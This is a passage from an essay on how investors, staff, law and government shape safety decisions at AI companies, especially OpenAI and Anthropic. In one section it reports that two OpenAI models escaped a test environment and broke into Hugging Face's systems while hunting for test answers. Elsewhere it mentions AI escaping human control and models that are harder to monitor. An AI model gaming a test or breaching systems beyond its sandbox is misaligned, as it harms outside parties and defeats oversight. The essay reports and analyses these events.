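*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) finds that if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, voting leads to the best outcome for society. That seems to conflict with the launch example, where a shareholder had to care about strangers 44 percent as much as about themselves. The results differ because a small shareholder feels responsible for a different share of the harm in each case.

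A shareholder with $10,000 of stock in the $500 billion company would gain $1,760 on average from the launch. In their 2017 paper, Hart and Zingales assumed that shareholders feel responsible only for the part of the harm that matches their holding. Here that part is $4,000, so this shareholder would vote to wait only if they gave the harm more than 44 percent of the weight they give their own money. But a shareholder who counted the whole $200 billion would vote to wait even with a weight of one fifty-millionth. Real people are probably somewhere in between, and nobody knows where, so we can't tell from the theory how AI shareholders would vote.

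Competition might reduce the profit owners give up by voting for care. Suppose a product costs $60 to make carelessly and $80 to make carefully. If it sells for $100, care costs the owners $20 a unit. If competition pushes the price down to $70, careful production would lose money, so owners who reject careless production would have to stop selling, but they would give up only $10 a unit. Hart and Zingales use this reasoning to question the common belief that competition always drives out good behaviour. They add that owners who badly want the company to survive may vote for careless production instead.

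Shareholders can also vote only on what reaches the ballot. American rules let companies leave out proposals about "ordinary business", with a disputed exception for important questions of public policy. Releasing a particular model would probably count as ordinary business, and shareholders would not have seen the test results. They could more plausibly vote on a general policy, such as whether outsiders must test every model. But institutions hold most shares, and many fund managers believe they must vote for the highest return. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Facebook's parent company, and *Exit vs. Voice* (2020) notes that this kind of pressure is not feasible where one person has a majority.

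### Harm that owners never pay for

Even investors who own only one company and care only about money have some reason to want it to be careful. Customers may leave a developer whose products hurt people, regulators may restrict it, and victims may sue. Gioino reports that OpenAI faces several lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for deaths. If the company loses, its owners lose money, so they should want it to prevent further cases.

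This pressure weakens as the harm grows. Under limited liability, people with a claim against a company can take what the company owns but not its shareholders' other property. The owners of a company worth $600 billion can therefore lose no more than $600 billion, even if courts hold the company responsible for all the harm.

| Harm to outsiders | Most the owners can lose | Share of the harm they bear |
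|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| $600 billion | $600 billion | 100% |
| $2 trillion | $600 billion | 30% |
| $10 trillion | $600 billion | 6% |

Lawsuits can therefore make owners careful about harms the company could pay for, but they do very little to deter harms that would ruin it. In the launch example, they give owners no extra reason for caution, because the disaster destroys the company before any victim gets to court.

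Insurance could in theory fill part of the gap. An insurer that covered the damage would charge a reckless company more, so its owners would notice the risk before a disaster happened. But no insurer could pay $10 trillion, and money would not compensate the people who died. Insurers collect from many customers to pay the few who suffer a loss, and a catastrophe that hits everyone at once leaves too few people to collect from.

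Venture capital funds also have reason to accept risk because a few very large successes usually provide most of their profit. Suppose a fund puts $50 million into each of twenty companies. Each company can follow a steady plan that makes the fund's stake worth $250 million, or take a gamble that has a one in ten chance of making it worth $3 billion and otherwise makes it worthless. The gamble is worth $300 million on average, so the fund prefers it. If all twenty companies gamble independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 percent. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company might well choose the steady plan.

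Spreading money across companies can thus make investors either more careful or less. It makes an index fund worry about a disaster that would damage the whole market, but it lets a venture fund tolerate the failure of any single company. Coffee points out in *The Coming Shift in Shareholder Activism* that hedge funds have small portfolios, so they cannot make up for a loss at one company with gains at the others. Venture funds are in a similar position. A venture fund that persuaded an AI company to delay would bear its share of the cost, while most of the benefit would go to other people and to companies in which the fund had no stake.

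Many of the pension funds and endowments that invest in venture funds own shares across the whole market, so a catastrophe would hurt them. But they usually leave decisions about individual companies to the venture funds' managers, whose pay depends on large successes.

### Why Tallarita looks to government

In a 2023 article on OpenAI, Tallarita doubts that either guardians or investors can handle catastrophic risk. Matteo Gatti explains the reasoning in a review for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship. A charter that strictly limited profit would put off investors, so the company would raise less money than rivals whose charters were vague about profit. If it succeeded anyway, another company could hire away its staff and use their knowledge without the limits. Tallarita says Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and his staff was like buying OpenAI without paying its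 shareholders.

No contract can cover every situation, so corporate governance mainly settles who decides when something unexpected happens. That works if the person in charge can still act. But if an AI system had escaped human control, it would no longer matter whether investors, trustees or the chief executive had the right to switch it off. Tallarita therefore calls for legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards, with good governance as a help in the meantime.

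Fried and Reiter think governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes so quickly, and Hart and Zingales are not confident that politics works efficiently. Companies may also use their money to weaken the rules, and investors who expect to profit from fast growth have a reason to fund that lobbying. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, argues that outside regulation remains essential and warns against letting corporations undermine it.

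But governments can make a company pay before a disaster, which investors cannot. A fine for skipping a required test falls due while the company is solvent, so limited liability does not weaken it. In the launch example, a guaranteed fine of more than $88 billion would make even selfish owners prefer to wait. Few governments would impose a fine that large, but governments could achieve the same result by requiring a licence before launch. Officials would then have to judge the test results themselves, and would need some of the scarce experts whom the companies are competing to hire.

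## What staff have used their leverage for since 2023

Since the revolt at OpenAI in November 2023, current and former staff of the leading AI companies have publicly pressed them over equity, secrecy, military contracts, politics and the pace of research. Most of their demands would have made the companies more careful or more open, which fits the view that staff keep executives in check. But few of these people gave anything up, and several of the concessions they won have other plausible explanations.

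| Episode | What staff asked for | Lever | What they got | Direction | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI exit agreements, May 2024 | No loss of equity for criticism | Publicity | Nearly everything, within about a week | Safety, through disclosure | One leaver risked most of his family's wealth |
| "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024 | Protection for staff who report risks | Publicity | Little from companies, some protection in a 2025 law | Safety | Possible harm to careers; six of 13 withheld their names |
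| OpenAI share sales, June 2024 | Equal terms for former staff | Complaints and publicity | Equal terms | Neither | Little |
| Court brief, April 2025 | Nonprofit control of OpenAI | Legal argument | Nonprofit control, probably for other reasons | Safety, if the directors use their power | Little |
| Military letter, February 2026 | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Speaking up | A Google contract with some limits | Safety | Little |
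| Super PAC dispute, June 2026 | Distance from a group that opposes strict AI rules | Speaking up, with a warning about departures | No second $25 million gift | Safety on rules, possibly speed on research | Little |
| Petition, July 2026 | Government help in building ways to slow AI | Signatures | Endorsement by two employers | Safety, but only later | Little |
| OpenAI dismissals, October 2026 | Outside audits and clear rules for staff | Publicity, after losing their jobs | A defence of the dismissals | Safety | Three jobs |

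### Equity as the price of silence

Several of OpenAI's safety and policy staff left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, who had helped lead a team working on the control of future superhuman AI, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Earlier leavers had rarely been so blunt, partly because OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, as the news site Vox revealed that month. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned.

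Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After Vox published its story, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents containing such provisions and his signature. Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units and released most of them from the promise.

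OpenAI had used these terms for years and dropped them within days of the publicity, which almost certainly caused the change. Kokotajlo's refusal had not been enough by itself. Publicity worked because every current employee and every researcher OpenAI hoped to hire would one day face the same paperwork. The demand protected the staff's savings, so it served their own interest as well as the public's. Kokotajlo's motives are easier to judge, because someone who cared only about money would have signed.

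The reversal removed a penalty for telling outsiders about danger, though it did not delay a model or add a test. Some former employees used that freedom almost at once. In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six, including all the current OpenAI employees, withheld their names.

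The signers pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them broke no law. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- a culture that tolerates open criticism;
- no retaliation against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

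OpenAI replied that it already had ways for staff to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. None of the leading developers publicly adopted all four commitments. In September 2025, California passed a law that protects some safety employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. The law covers part of what the signers wanted, but it came 15 months after the letter and had many other supporters, so the letter deserves only a little of the credit.

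### Former employees in court

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Four of them had signed the letter on whistleblowing. OpenAI was then planning to take control of its business away from the nonprofit board. The twelve argued that the nonprofit's control was central to the company's mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people like them.

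About three weeks after the former employees' brief, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. OpenAI attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, so the timing alone doesn't show that the brief was effective. The attorneys general could have tried to block the plan, whereas the former employees no longer had any labour to withhold. Their testimony may have made the officials' case easier to argue, though it is hard to say by how much.

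Greed is an unlikely motive, because any signer who still held equity was arguing against a change meant to make OpenAI more attractive to investors. Whether the public gained depends on what the nonprofit's directors do with their power. Fried and Reiter think such directors can make a company less safe, so they would probably not call the result a gain.

### Letters on military use

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI circulated a petition, "We Will Not Be Divided", opposing the use of their companies' AI for mass surveillance and for weapons that can kill without human oversight. According to the petition, the Department of War was threatening to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, against Anthropic. The signers were therefore siding with a rival in its dispute with a customer their own employers wanted.

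Lee (2026) counted 176 verified signers from Google and 47 from OpenAI in the petition's first days. Google had about 187,000 employees, so fewer than one in a thousand had signed. By contrast, 3,000 people had signed the letter against Project Maven in 2018. Signers could remain anonymous, which made signing less risky but also made it harder for Google to tell whether it might lose anyone important.

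Google had nonetheless agreed by May to supply AI for classified military work. Its contract contains limits close to what the signers wanted, but it bars autonomous weapons only where they lack "appropriate" human oversight, a word open to wide interpretation. Google's lawyers may also have wanted such limits for their own reasons.

Staff may have had more effect at Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that after the company clashed with the Pentagon, its researchers complicated its attempts to reach a deal. If so, employees can make it harder for executives to reach a compromise they want. But a compromise that fails quietly leaves little evidence, and Curi does not say what the researchers threatened or which terms they objected to.

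### How OpenAI's staff objected to a super PAC

Leading the Future, a super PAC formed in 2025, supports candidates friendly to the AI industry and has campaigned against some who want stricter rules. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future and its main opponents both accept some regulation, and they disagree mostly about whether a single federal standard should replace state laws.

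Leading the Future announced that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. OpenAI employees criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). At a meeting in May 2026, employees questioned Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future.

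Lehane had already tried to separate the two. Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that Lehane told employees in February that OpenAI would not give to political action committees, and told CNN that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending. But his history made the distinction less convincing. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Transformer, in *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, that the group's founders had consulted him in 2025. She said he was not currently involved, and Lehane criticised some of the group's tactics.

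On June 1, 2026, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post about the dispute for staff, according to internal messages reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). In the post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, OpenAI wrote that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that no outside political group spoke for the company. OpenAI did not promise that the Brockmans would stop giving.

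Staff went on objecting for ten days. They argued, among other things, that researchers who disliked the donations might leave for Anthropic, which would slow OpenAI in the race to build AI that can improve itself. This argument was about speed and had little to do with whether AI needs rules, but it served a cause that supporters of regulation favoured.

Executives who want to win that race have a reason to heed this argument whatever they think of regulation. But staff can use it to win only concessions that would delay the company less than their departures would. If losing a group of researchers would set OpenAI back by a month, its leaders might give up a political donation to keep them but would not agree to a six-month pause. The argument may even discourage a pause, because its premise is that falling behind is the harm to avoid.

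Brockman then wrote to staff that he felt terrible about the group becoming "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He made no public announcement, and the news came out only when the *New York Times* reported it on September 30.

### Who changed Brockman's mind

According to Lovely's headline, employees forced Brockman to back down. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC with an obvious interest in claiming a victory, attributed the reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, puts more weight on a wider backlash from many Americans against AI and the data centres that run it.

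The wider backlash surely made the donation more awkward, but some of the evidence for it comes too late to explain Brockman's decision. For example, about a hundred Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse the group's money, but only months after he had written to staff. He also told only his colleagues, which suggests he was trying to calm the office, since someone trying to escape public anger would have had good reason to announce the change.

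The payment schedule is evidence against this. Leading the Future had told the *New York Times* that the second gift would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, so it was already two months late when the June protest began. Brockman had also said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. He may already have been losing interest, perhaps because of earlier complaints from staff, or he may have been waiting for unreported reasons.

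Staff pressure is probably the main reason Brockman told employees in June that he planned no further gift. It is much less certain that he would have given more without that pressure, and he left himself free to donate later. The money belonged to him and his wife, so even if staff changed his mind, they changed an executive's private decision, not the company's.

The effect on the public was small at best. Leading the Future still received at least $75 million from the Brockmans and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had given $50 million. The group also got the result it wanted when Alex Bores lost the New York congressional primary that June.

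### From political donations to company policy

Curi reports that employees believe they also helped bring about a larger change, OpenAI's move from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. In September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. This is clearly a push toward safety, because such rules would bind OpenAI itself.

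OpenAI says the growing power of its models drove its policy, although a spokesperson acknowledged "a lot of debate" inside the company. Some people close to the companies told Curi that executives had also adapted to political pressure and, once regulation looked inevitable, tried to shape it in their favour. Some people with no reason to flatter the staff gave their account some support. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers, and a source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

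All these pressures grew during the same few months, so nobody can fully separate their effects. The most plausible explanation is that staff made it harder for executives to keep opposing regulation, while events made supporting regulation easier. If so, staff leverage may have affected when executives changed their position more than which way they changed it.

Some employees also donated their own money to political causes. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI's top-donating staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, although Brockman wanted him to lose. According to Stan, some OpenAI staff also promised the Guardrails Alliance a combined total of more than $200,000 in July. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) reports that tech workers and unions had launched the group in June as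 a $5 million counterweight to the industry's much larger political funds.

These donors were opposing a powerful colleague, Brockman, whose unpaid $25 million was about 125 times as large as their pool. If staff pressure did stop that payment, complaining at work had far more effect on the money in politics than donating did.

Anthropic's staff faced no such conflict. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for more regulation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, a committee that had also received large gifts from a few of his employees. Staff of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the committee more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Because Anthropic already agreed with its staff, their donations are not evidence that they restrained their employer.

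### The petition to pace AI development

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a test that OpenAI was giving them. Days later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier".

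The signers warned that AI systems might soon do AI research themselves, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow the most advanced development. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan, "They don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

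*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the launch-day list of 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by thezvi, gives an early estimate that 9.8 percent of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because they rely on LinkedIn for headcounts, and many staff at these companies do not work on AI models.

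OpenAI's count later reached 394, still below 4 percent on that estimate. In November 2023, 97 percent of its staff had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The comparison is somewhat unfair because employees in 2023 all faced the immediate collapse of their company. But it suggests that staff unite far more easily to save their company than to prepare for slowing it down.

It is also doubtful that the petition was staff pressure at all. Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Altman did not sign (The Standard, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*), but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording (Axios, 2026). Employees may have started the effort and persuaded their leaders to join. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI employee, had coined the term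 "pacing" that the petition made popular. But by the time the petition appeared, the signers and two of their largest employers were asking the government for the same thing.

Critics objected to the petition for different reasons. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the companies "could just stop". Others suspected established firms of using safety to keep out competitors, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, accused the signers of "softpedaling" the danger.

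Sinofsky's objection is too hasty, because if one company stops, a less careful rival may take its place. The signers gave this competitive pressure as their reason for turning to the government. The suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss. A slowdown that binds everyone costs a company's shareholders much less than stopping alone, because no rival can take its customers. Employees with valuable equity could therefore support the petition without expecting to lose much of it. Their signatures are weak evidence of what they would sacrifice, though this does not make them insincere.

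The petition still counts as a push toward safety, since its signers wanted tools that could one day restrain their own employers. Whether it reduced any risk depends on what governments build. More immediately, it may have made a slowdown respectable to discuss, because employees who want to raise the subject can now point to the chief scientist's signature.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Wang managed safety programmes.

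OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations. It did not disclose specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (AP, 2026) reports that the company called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust", while they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety.

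Their own account is in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each of them described a different situation:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote elsewhere. The letter adds that internal rules for the investigation were still changing as he worked.
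- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but that this did not happen. After opening a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that humans can monitor it. He said he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed.

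All three denied leaking information for a September news article about a new OpenAI model that might be harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had undermined their work. They also objected to rumours about a memo meant for the board, which they said nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

The researchers accept that Wang opened a sensitive email and that Korbak and Balesni dealt closely with outsiders. The two sides disagree about what the rules were and whether this broke them. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case, but outsiders cannot check its claim that the violations were clear without those details. The researchers' account is more specific, but they chose which details to include.

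The timing also fits both accounts. A company that wanted to intimidate its safety staff might dismiss several of them together, but an investigation prompted by one leak might also uncover several unrelated breaches, some by people not involved in the leak. Evidence of how OpenAI treats similar breaches by staff who do not work on safety would help decide between the two accounts.

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors long-term access, to avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor, and to write clear rules for working with outside organisations. All these demands push toward safety, and at least the first concerns a commitment Altman had made publicly weeks earlier. By then the three researchers had no work to withhold. They ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan employees had used in November 2023 when nearly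 all of them were threatening to leave.

Employees' collective leverage does not protect them individually. OpenAI's board could not run the company without the roughly 700 employees who protested in 2023, but in 2026 the company could manage without three specialists, even though their skills were in short supply. Safety staff may be especially exposed because they handle sensitive information and often need to discuss it with outsiders, which gives a suspicious employer more possible violations to find.

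The researchers feared that the dismissals would make former colleagues afraid to speak. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic still talked to the press in November, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. This is evidence against complete silence, but it does not show whether staff speak less freely inside OpenAI, since people who feel unable to object at work may be more inclined to call a reporter.

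### Pay, share sales and faster releases

Staff have also used their leverage to get richer, usually with less publicity. In June 2024 CNBC reported complaints about OpenAI's share sales. The company had let current employees sell up to $10 million of equity in a tender offer but had limited some former employees to $2 million. Soon after the complaints became public, OpenAI promised both groups the same terms. The change was fair to people who had earned their equity, but it did not address the safety of OpenAI's models.

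Competing job offers have been even more effective. After Meta hired several of OpenAI's researchers in 2025, OpenAI's research chief told staff that its leaders were revising pay, according to a message published by *Wired*. Pay packages for the most sought-after people in the industry reached hundreds of millions of dollars that year, Curi reports, and some researchers also won favourable vesting schedules. Researchers could get these terms by showing a manager another offer, without having to write an open letter.

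Share sales have grown as well. *Greg Brockman Brushes Off OpenAI Leadership Changes Amid Shake-Up* (Hunt, 2026) mentions a $7 billion tender offer at OpenAI in August 2026. That averages about $670,000 for each of the roughly 10,500 employees in the LinkedIn estimate, though the real amounts must vary widely. It is unclear whether staff demanded the sale or OpenAI offered it to keep them from leaving. Staff may have had leverage either way, since an employer that expects people to quit can give them what they want before they ask.

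No comparable public campaign for a faster release has come to light. This is only weak evidence that staff don't want faster releases, because an engineer who wants to launch a model sooner usually has executives on the same side and so has little reason to gather signatures or call a journalist. Such pressure would appear in planning meetings, requests for more computing power, or moves to companies that release models faster. Leike's complaint about products suggests that safety was losing some of these internal contests, but it doesn't show whether staff or executives were pushing harder for launches.

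Public conflicts are an unrepresentative sample of what staff ask for. Suppose employees make 1,000 demands of their managers in a year, 900 for pay or speed and 100 for caution. If 1 percent of the demands for pay or speed and 20 percent of the demands for caution reach the press, outsiders will hear about nine of the former and 20 of the latter. About 69 percent of the demands they hear about will favour caution, compared with 10 percent of all demands.

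These numbers are invented, and the true bias could be smaller. Staff also win some safety arguments that outsiders never hear about, such as when a researcher persuades a manager to run one more test. The public record omits these successes too, so it cannot show how often staff succeed when they ask for more care. Internal records of release decisions would be far more informative, especially if they showed who asked for a delay, who wanted an earlier date, and whom the company listened to.

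## What investors have asked of OpenAI and Anthropic

Investors usually make their demands through funding terms and rarely write open letters. OpenAI's funding rounds of 2024 and 2025 are the clearest case of investors pressing a leading AI company since Altman's return. They wanted uncapped profits and a more conventional company. No investor is publicly known to have asked OpenAI or Anthropic to release a model sooner, and very few have asked for a delay. Much of the discussion of investor pressure, especially at Anthropic, is still prediction.

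### Funding with a deadline

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. According to press reports, investors received notes that would turn into equity only if OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company and removed the cap on their returns. If that took more than two years, they could ask for their money back or renegotiate the price.

The Japanese technology investor SoftBank set a tighter deadline in March 2025, when it led a round of up to $40 billion. It told its shareholders that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Across the two rounds, OpenAI risked losing as much as $26.6 billion.

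Fried and Reiter cite legal scholar Gad Weiss's warning that venture capitalists who invest in stages can use the next payment to make a company give safety a lower priority. SoftBank invested in OpenAI in stages, but the condition it disclosed concerned the company's legal structure, not its models.

The deadlines may not have changed OpenAI's plans much, because its executives also wanted to restructure. In December 2024 the company argued publicly that investors would not supply such large sums without conventional equity. The contracts are separate evidence that investors insisted, which matters because executives can find it convenient to blame investors for something they already want. Most likely, both sides wanted the restructuring, and the deadlines made it hard for OpenAI to postpone or abandon it.

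Removing the cap on investors' returns had a limited effect on the case for a risky launch. A cap makes investors more cautious only when the company is close to reaching it, because they then gain little from further growth. An investor who bought at a $157 billion valuation with a tenfold cap would not have reached it until OpenAI was worth about $1.6 trillion, ignoring later share issues. The cap mattered more to OpenAI's earliest backers, who had bought at much lower valuations.

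### What the attorneys general got in return

OpenAI could not restructure over the objections of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both oversee charities, and OpenAI's business belonged to one. SoftBank's deadline probably strengthened their position, because a long court fight could have cost OpenAI $20 billion. In May 2025 the company dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and in October it completed the restructuring on these terms:

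| Party | Share of the business | What it gained or kept | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) | 26% | Power to appoint and remove every director | Its claim to profits above the cap |
| Microsoft | About 27% | Rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and a promise of $250 billion in cloud purchases | First refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing power |
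| Other investors and staff | About 47% | Ordinary shares with no cap on returns | Any prospect of a company free of the nonprofit |

SoftBank paid the rest of its investment by the end of December. Investors got the financial changes they had asked for in 2024, but the nonprofit kept control, as the attorneys general wanted.

Microsoft also gained protection from the nonprofit's directors. The directors could previously decide alone when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, and Microsoft had no rights to such a system. Under the October 2025 terms, an independent panel must confirm that decision, and Microsoft's rights also cover these more advanced models. The directors therefore lost a way to keep a powerful system from a commercial partner, although Microsoft's rights are subject to safety guardrails.

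California's terms gave the nonprofit back some power. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the nonprofit's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware wanted at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

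Altman or someone he designates still makes the ordinary decision to release a model, so the committee has to intervene against the chief executive. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the terms were stronger than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have handed out grants. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill thought it would be hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board himself.

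On paper, this was a gain for safety that investors had not asked for. The public got it because OpenAI happened to have started as a charity, so two elected attorneys general could withhold their approval. No attorney general had comparable power over Anthropic, which has been a business since it was founded.

Investor pressure may yet lead OpenAI to seek changes to the settlement. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure kept it from listing at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general for looser terms. OpenAI filed preliminary papers in June 2026 to list its shares but later postponed the listing. It has not publicly asked for looser terms.

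### A record listing that sold very little control

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The banks that managed the sale then used an option to buy 15 percent more shares, bringing the total to the $93.5 billion that Anthropic reported at closing. Zinner says the company will keep about $117 billion, including the $26 billion private sale, after subtracting fees and about $2 billion that went to existing shareholders who sold stock.

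Suppliers had already promised nearly half of the money raised in the private sale. Google's purchase of about $10 billion reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from Google by the same amount, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards its earlier commitment. The sale still weakened these two suppliers' leverage, because Anthropic would have had to meet conditions to draw on that financing, and neither company can now withhold the cash.

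Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers did not act responsibly, and that its own safeguards might be inadequate. Such warnings partly serve to protect the company legally, since shareholders who have read about a danger will struggle to claim later that the company hid it. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

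Buyers of the shares therefore had notice that Anthropic might give up profit for its mission, and that its business might not survive a slowdown that rivals did not share. These two warnings may conflict. A shareholder who later complained about a costly delay could cite the second, and Anthropic could cite the first in response.

The buyers got almost no say over which would prevail. Anthropic had planned to give its founders extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Large investors have opposed such arrangements for years but keep buying the shares. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, such companies have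 beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, so buyers have had little financial reason to refuse.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that some investors might pay less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Some may have, but a record sale gives no sign of a large discount. Nobody can know what Anthropic would have sold for with an ordinary charter.

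Anthropic's charter does protect it from one kind of investor pressure, the pressure to accept a high takeover bid. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. In 2022 Twitter's directors might have thought Elon Musk the wrong owner, but his offer was so high that Gadinis believes they had a legal duty to accept it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh other interests. This resembles Hart and Zingales's example of the "dirty" bidder, except that anyone bidding for Anthropic would also have to win over the founders.

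### How shareholders without votes could still press Anthropic

A shareholder who cannot outvote the founders can still sell. If selling lowers the share price, it becomes more expensive for Anthropic to raise money later, though the sale takes no money from the company directly because another investor buys the shares.

To raise another $100 billion at $88.91 a share, the closing price on its second day of trading, Anthropic would have to issue about 1.1 billion new shares, or roughly 7 percent of existing shares. At half that price it would have to issue 2.2 billion, or 13 percent, and the combined stake of existing owners, including staff, would shrink by twice as much.

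Anthropic may well need more money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic also has computing commitments to meet. The listing has made the problem less urgent, and Anthropic probably has enough cash to ignore a bad month in the market, though several bad years would be much harder to ignore.

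Investors could also make Anthropic more careful by asking questions. Gadinis expects Anthropic to disclose much more about itself as a listed company, partly because securities law requires it and partly because the company will want shareholders' trust. Investors' questions would push the company toward safety if they concerned tests and incidents. But analysts may ask mostly about revenue, and Anthropic has been listed for only a few weeks, so there has been little chance to find out.

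### The trust's power over the board

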